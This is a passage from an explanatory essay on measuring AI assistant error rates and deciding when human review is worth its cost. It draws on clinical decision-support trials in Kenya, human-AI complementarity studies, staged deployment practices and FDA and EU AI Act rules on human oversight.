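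The value of d is often a guess too, and 80% may be too high. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides rare figures from ordinary work. Staff at 16 clinics in Kenya could request advice on a patient from GPT-4o. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. The clinicians disregarded it in 48 of those cases, or 42%. They adopted it at least in part in the other 67, although follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm as a result.

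By contrast, the researchers found that when the clinician's first notes contained a risk, the tool led the clinician to reduce or remove it only 22% of the time, so staff seemed much more willing to follow bad advice than good. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because following helpful advice meant changing the plan, while a clinician could count as following harmful advice by changing nothing. An audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, for example where the model had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the notes. The 42% may therefore understate how well staff spot a new error. It is still far below 80%, and at 40% the pension transfer would have an expected loss of £600 after the check.

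One reason for a low d is that people and models may make the same mistakes, even when they don't rely on the same outdated article. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The AI got 65.3% right. Committees of people working without it got another 12.7% right, only a little over a third of the items the AI got wrong. Using a second model as the checker may be worse. On held-out items, pairing either Claude Sonnet or Gemini with people had more potential to improve results than pairing the two models with each other.

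Errors can also repeat. One wrong article may produce the same wrong answer for 300 employees, and the losses then occur together. But the officer who spots the error once can correct it for everybody, so checking even a small sample of answers may be worth more than the formula implies.

The calculation gives a defensible answer only if L includes the losses of everyone affected. The employer pays £3 for the check on the physiotherapy answer, while the employee loses the £500, so an employer that counted only its own losses would drop the check.

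### Why a benchmark score is not the error rate

If a vendor says its model scores 95% on a pensions exam, it would be a mistake for the employer to put 5% into the formula, because employees' questions, unlike exam questions, often leave out facts needed to answer them. An employee who asks "Will my pension change if I go part-time?" may not know that the answer depends on the year she joined.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models on ten medical scenarios and found that members of the public did far worse with the models than the models did alone. When the models had the full scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with a participant, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and far fewer of the participants' final answers included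 one. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their ordinary resources, mostly web searches, as for people who used a model.

Accuracy fell at two points. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models then offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

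Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with real users, did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When a language model played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but leave open whether their users will do better. An employer can find out whether an assistant helps its employees only by watching them use it.

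An overall score also averages across tasks on which a model may be very good or very bad. A 2023 experiment with management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), made this unevenness famous. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, consultants with GPT-4 did up to 40% better than those without it on work within the model's abilities, but 19 percentage points worse on a task outside them. GPT-4 is long obsolete and a current model might well manage the task it failed, so the results are no longer a good guide to what AI can do. The study's method is still useful because it compared people with and without the model on each kind of task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described leading systems as "jagged", able to answer expert science questions but prone to miscounting the objects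 in a picture.

### Whether adding a person helps

Adding a human reviewer to a good model does not always improve its decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

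| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The HR officer with the 200 pension questions fits this pattern, because the assistant improved her score but would have scored higher on its own.

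Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. They cite two tasks from the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. On the bird task, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On the hotel review task, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The employer may therefore find that a review by an experienced pensions officer is worth paying for when a review by a new recruit isn't.

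The experiments predate most work with language models, but newer studies have found something similar. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans. On a 100-point scale of how fully a plan covered what experts required, the physicians scored 53 alone and 66 with an AI tool. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. However, the scale measures completeness, which is a strength of language models, and no patient received any of these plans. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of AI help improved people's answers when the AI was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong.

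This is an argument against token human reviewers, but it doesn't justify removing people wherever the assistant scores higher, because average accuracy gives all errors equal weight. For example, an officer might lower the average by introducing three mistakes in leave balances, but save an employee £50,000 by stopping one in a pension transfer.

A person and an assistant may work best together when each handles whole parts of the task, such as when the assistant finds the rule and an officer applies it. Only three of the 106 experiments tried a fixed division of this kind. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either the person or the assistant alone, but with so few experiments that could easily be chance.

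### A trial with real patients

Nearly all this evidence comes from exercises in which nobody gets hurt. The best exception is a later trial in the same Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without a newer version of the tool. The tool, again based on GPT-4o, read their notes as they typed and showed green for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officers could ignore it.

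The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In the raw figures, failure was slightly more common with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable because some clinics supplied very different shares of the two groups. One supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the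 failure rate, and its result makes an effect that large unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were over 70% higher with the tool. But officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. An earlier and larger study at the clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. Given both studies, better notes should not be treated as proof of better results.

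Fourteen days may also have been too short for the trial to detect some missed diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. The clinical officer, Njeri, credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with such a defect might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no failure.

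Physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the 1,000 fully, 57.3% partly and the rest not at all. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since they had judged over 90% of the outputs safe, they presumably objected mostly to officers ignoring part of good advice. The physicians attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool, though a trial of this size could miss a rare harm.

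The clinics belong to one private network with regular audits and good supplies, so the tool may have had less room to help than it would elsewhere. It cost about four US cents per patient, and consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so even a small benefit might justify it. In the Chinese trial, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist saved doctors time. Tao and colleagues report that participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for matched colleagues who did not take part.

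### Measuring the assistant before and after release

An employer can collect the same kinds of evidence on a smaller scale. It would start with a test set of real questions from the HR inbox, with names removed and spelling mistakes left in. Real questions contain local details that public exams don't cover. In the first Kenyan study, for example, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although the clinics are about 1,800 metres above sea level.

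The team needs roughly 750 unrelated questions to measure an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1,500 records in that study because cases from the same setting tend to resemble each other, so each additional record adds less information. The team would likewise need more questions if a third of the employer's questions concerned one article. Testing is hardest for rare, expensive questions. For the expected loss on a pension transfer to fall to £20 after a check that catches 80% of errors, p must be below 0.2%, and showing this takes about 1,500 correct answers in a row. Few employers receive that many questions about transfers in a decade, so testing alone can't justify leaving them to the assistant.

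People also have to grade the answers, and they disagree. The Kenyan reviewers attended a half-day workshop and practised on 30 records that four senior colleagues had already scored. Even so, one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 most serious safety concerns. The employer should have two officers grade each answer separately and discuss any differences.

The next step is silent running. For a month, the assistant answers every question that reaches the HR desk, but nobody sees its answers at the time. Officers reply as usual, and a specialist later grades both sets of replies. This carries almost no risk and gives the team two of its figures, the assistant's error rate on live questions and the error rate of the officers it would replace or support. The team can't measure d this way, because officers can't catch errors in answers they never see. Silent running also misses the follow-up questions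 that employees would ask the assistant.

The team can then release the assistant in stages, by task as well as by number of users. It might open leave questions to one department, then to everyone, and add benefits claims only after officers have shown that they catch most of the errors. To compare officers with and without the assistant fairly, the team should choose at random who gets it first. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician can't easily switch between working with the tool and without it. Randomising by question would have the same problem here, because an HR officer who learned a rule from the assistant would still know it when answering the next question without it.

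Each stage needs a stopping condition, written down beforehand. In the trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a suspension. The employer could set a rule to withdraw the assistant from benefits claims if more than 3% of sampled answers are wrong. Someone also has to check that the software enforces the stages. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool.

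After release, an error log should record the question, the passages the search returned, the answer, the model version, what the person decided and what harm the mistake caused. Complaints will miss some errors, because employees can't report a wrong answer if they never learn it was wrong. The team therefore also has to grade a random sample of accepted answers.

Officers should learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that gave participants this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when participants got feedback and worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. But it would cost an employer little to send officers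 a monthly list of approved answers that turned out to be wrong.

The measured error rate applies only to the version of the product that was tested. If the supplier updates the model, or the team changes the system prompt, the search or the articles, p may change. The team should keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same test, and compare their answers question by question. Two versions may each get 15 of 750 questions wrong, but if the new one's errors all concern maternity pay, it is not an equal replacement. The team should also add new questions regularly, because if developers adjust a product until it passes one fixed test, that test will overstate how good the product is.

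### Letting the assistant hand over

Even when a question is within its scope, the assistant can abstain (say that it can't give a reliable answer) and pass the question to a person.

Low confidence is the obvious trigger for handing an answer to a person, but this works only if answers with low confidence are wrong more often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers on benefits claims are wrong and the assistant hands officers the 100 with the lowest confidence. If those 100 contain 12 of the errors, the error rate among the other 900 is 0.9%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 100 will contain about two errors and the rate among the rest will still be 2%, for the same amount of work by the officers.

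Attempts to route each item to either a person or the AI have had discouraging results so far. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, sending every item to whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the routing methods tested raised it consistently across tasks. People who saw the AI's output also corrected fewer of its errors, which is a reason not to attach the assistant's draft when it hands a question to a person.

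Fixed rules that don't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability are cruder but easier to test. The employer's assistant could hand a question to an officer whenever the search finds no relevant passage, two articles conflict, the question belongs to a group the assistant answered badly in the last test, or the employee is about to do something irreversible. The team should count unnecessary hand-overs, as it does wrongly blocked questions, because an assistant that passes on half of its questions saves little time. It should also measure how long people wait, because an employee with a deadline may act on a guess if no officer replies.

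### Legal limits on the choice

In some fields, the law restricts which tasks a team may give to software and on what terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, discussed in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

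In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions with a new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate". The guidance gives examples of what that phrase means but doesn't define it. The leniency doesn't cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event.

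Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now treats urgency as part of the condition on independent review, because a professional may have no time in an emergency to examine the reasons for a recommendation. The guidance does not settle which decisions count as time-critical. It also does not address AI, and it covers only tools for professionals, so a company whose chatbot advises patients directly can't rely on this exemption, however low the chatbot's error rate.

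The exemption requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. A product could meet that condition while its users catch hardly any errors, so a hospital still has to measure d for itself. Regulators also differ on which tools they cover. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool in the clinics' trial was outside its remit.

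The EU's AI Act applies its high-risk rules to a list of uses. In employment, the list includes recruitment and decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work. It covers an assistant that decides who gets promoted, but probably not one that explains the leave policy. Because of the extension in July 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with these rules.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under a separate duty, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For high-risk uses, an employer couldn't drop human oversight just because p × d × L came to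 less than £3. It would also struggle to argue that an officer who approves forty drafts in ten minutes is overseeing the system effectively.
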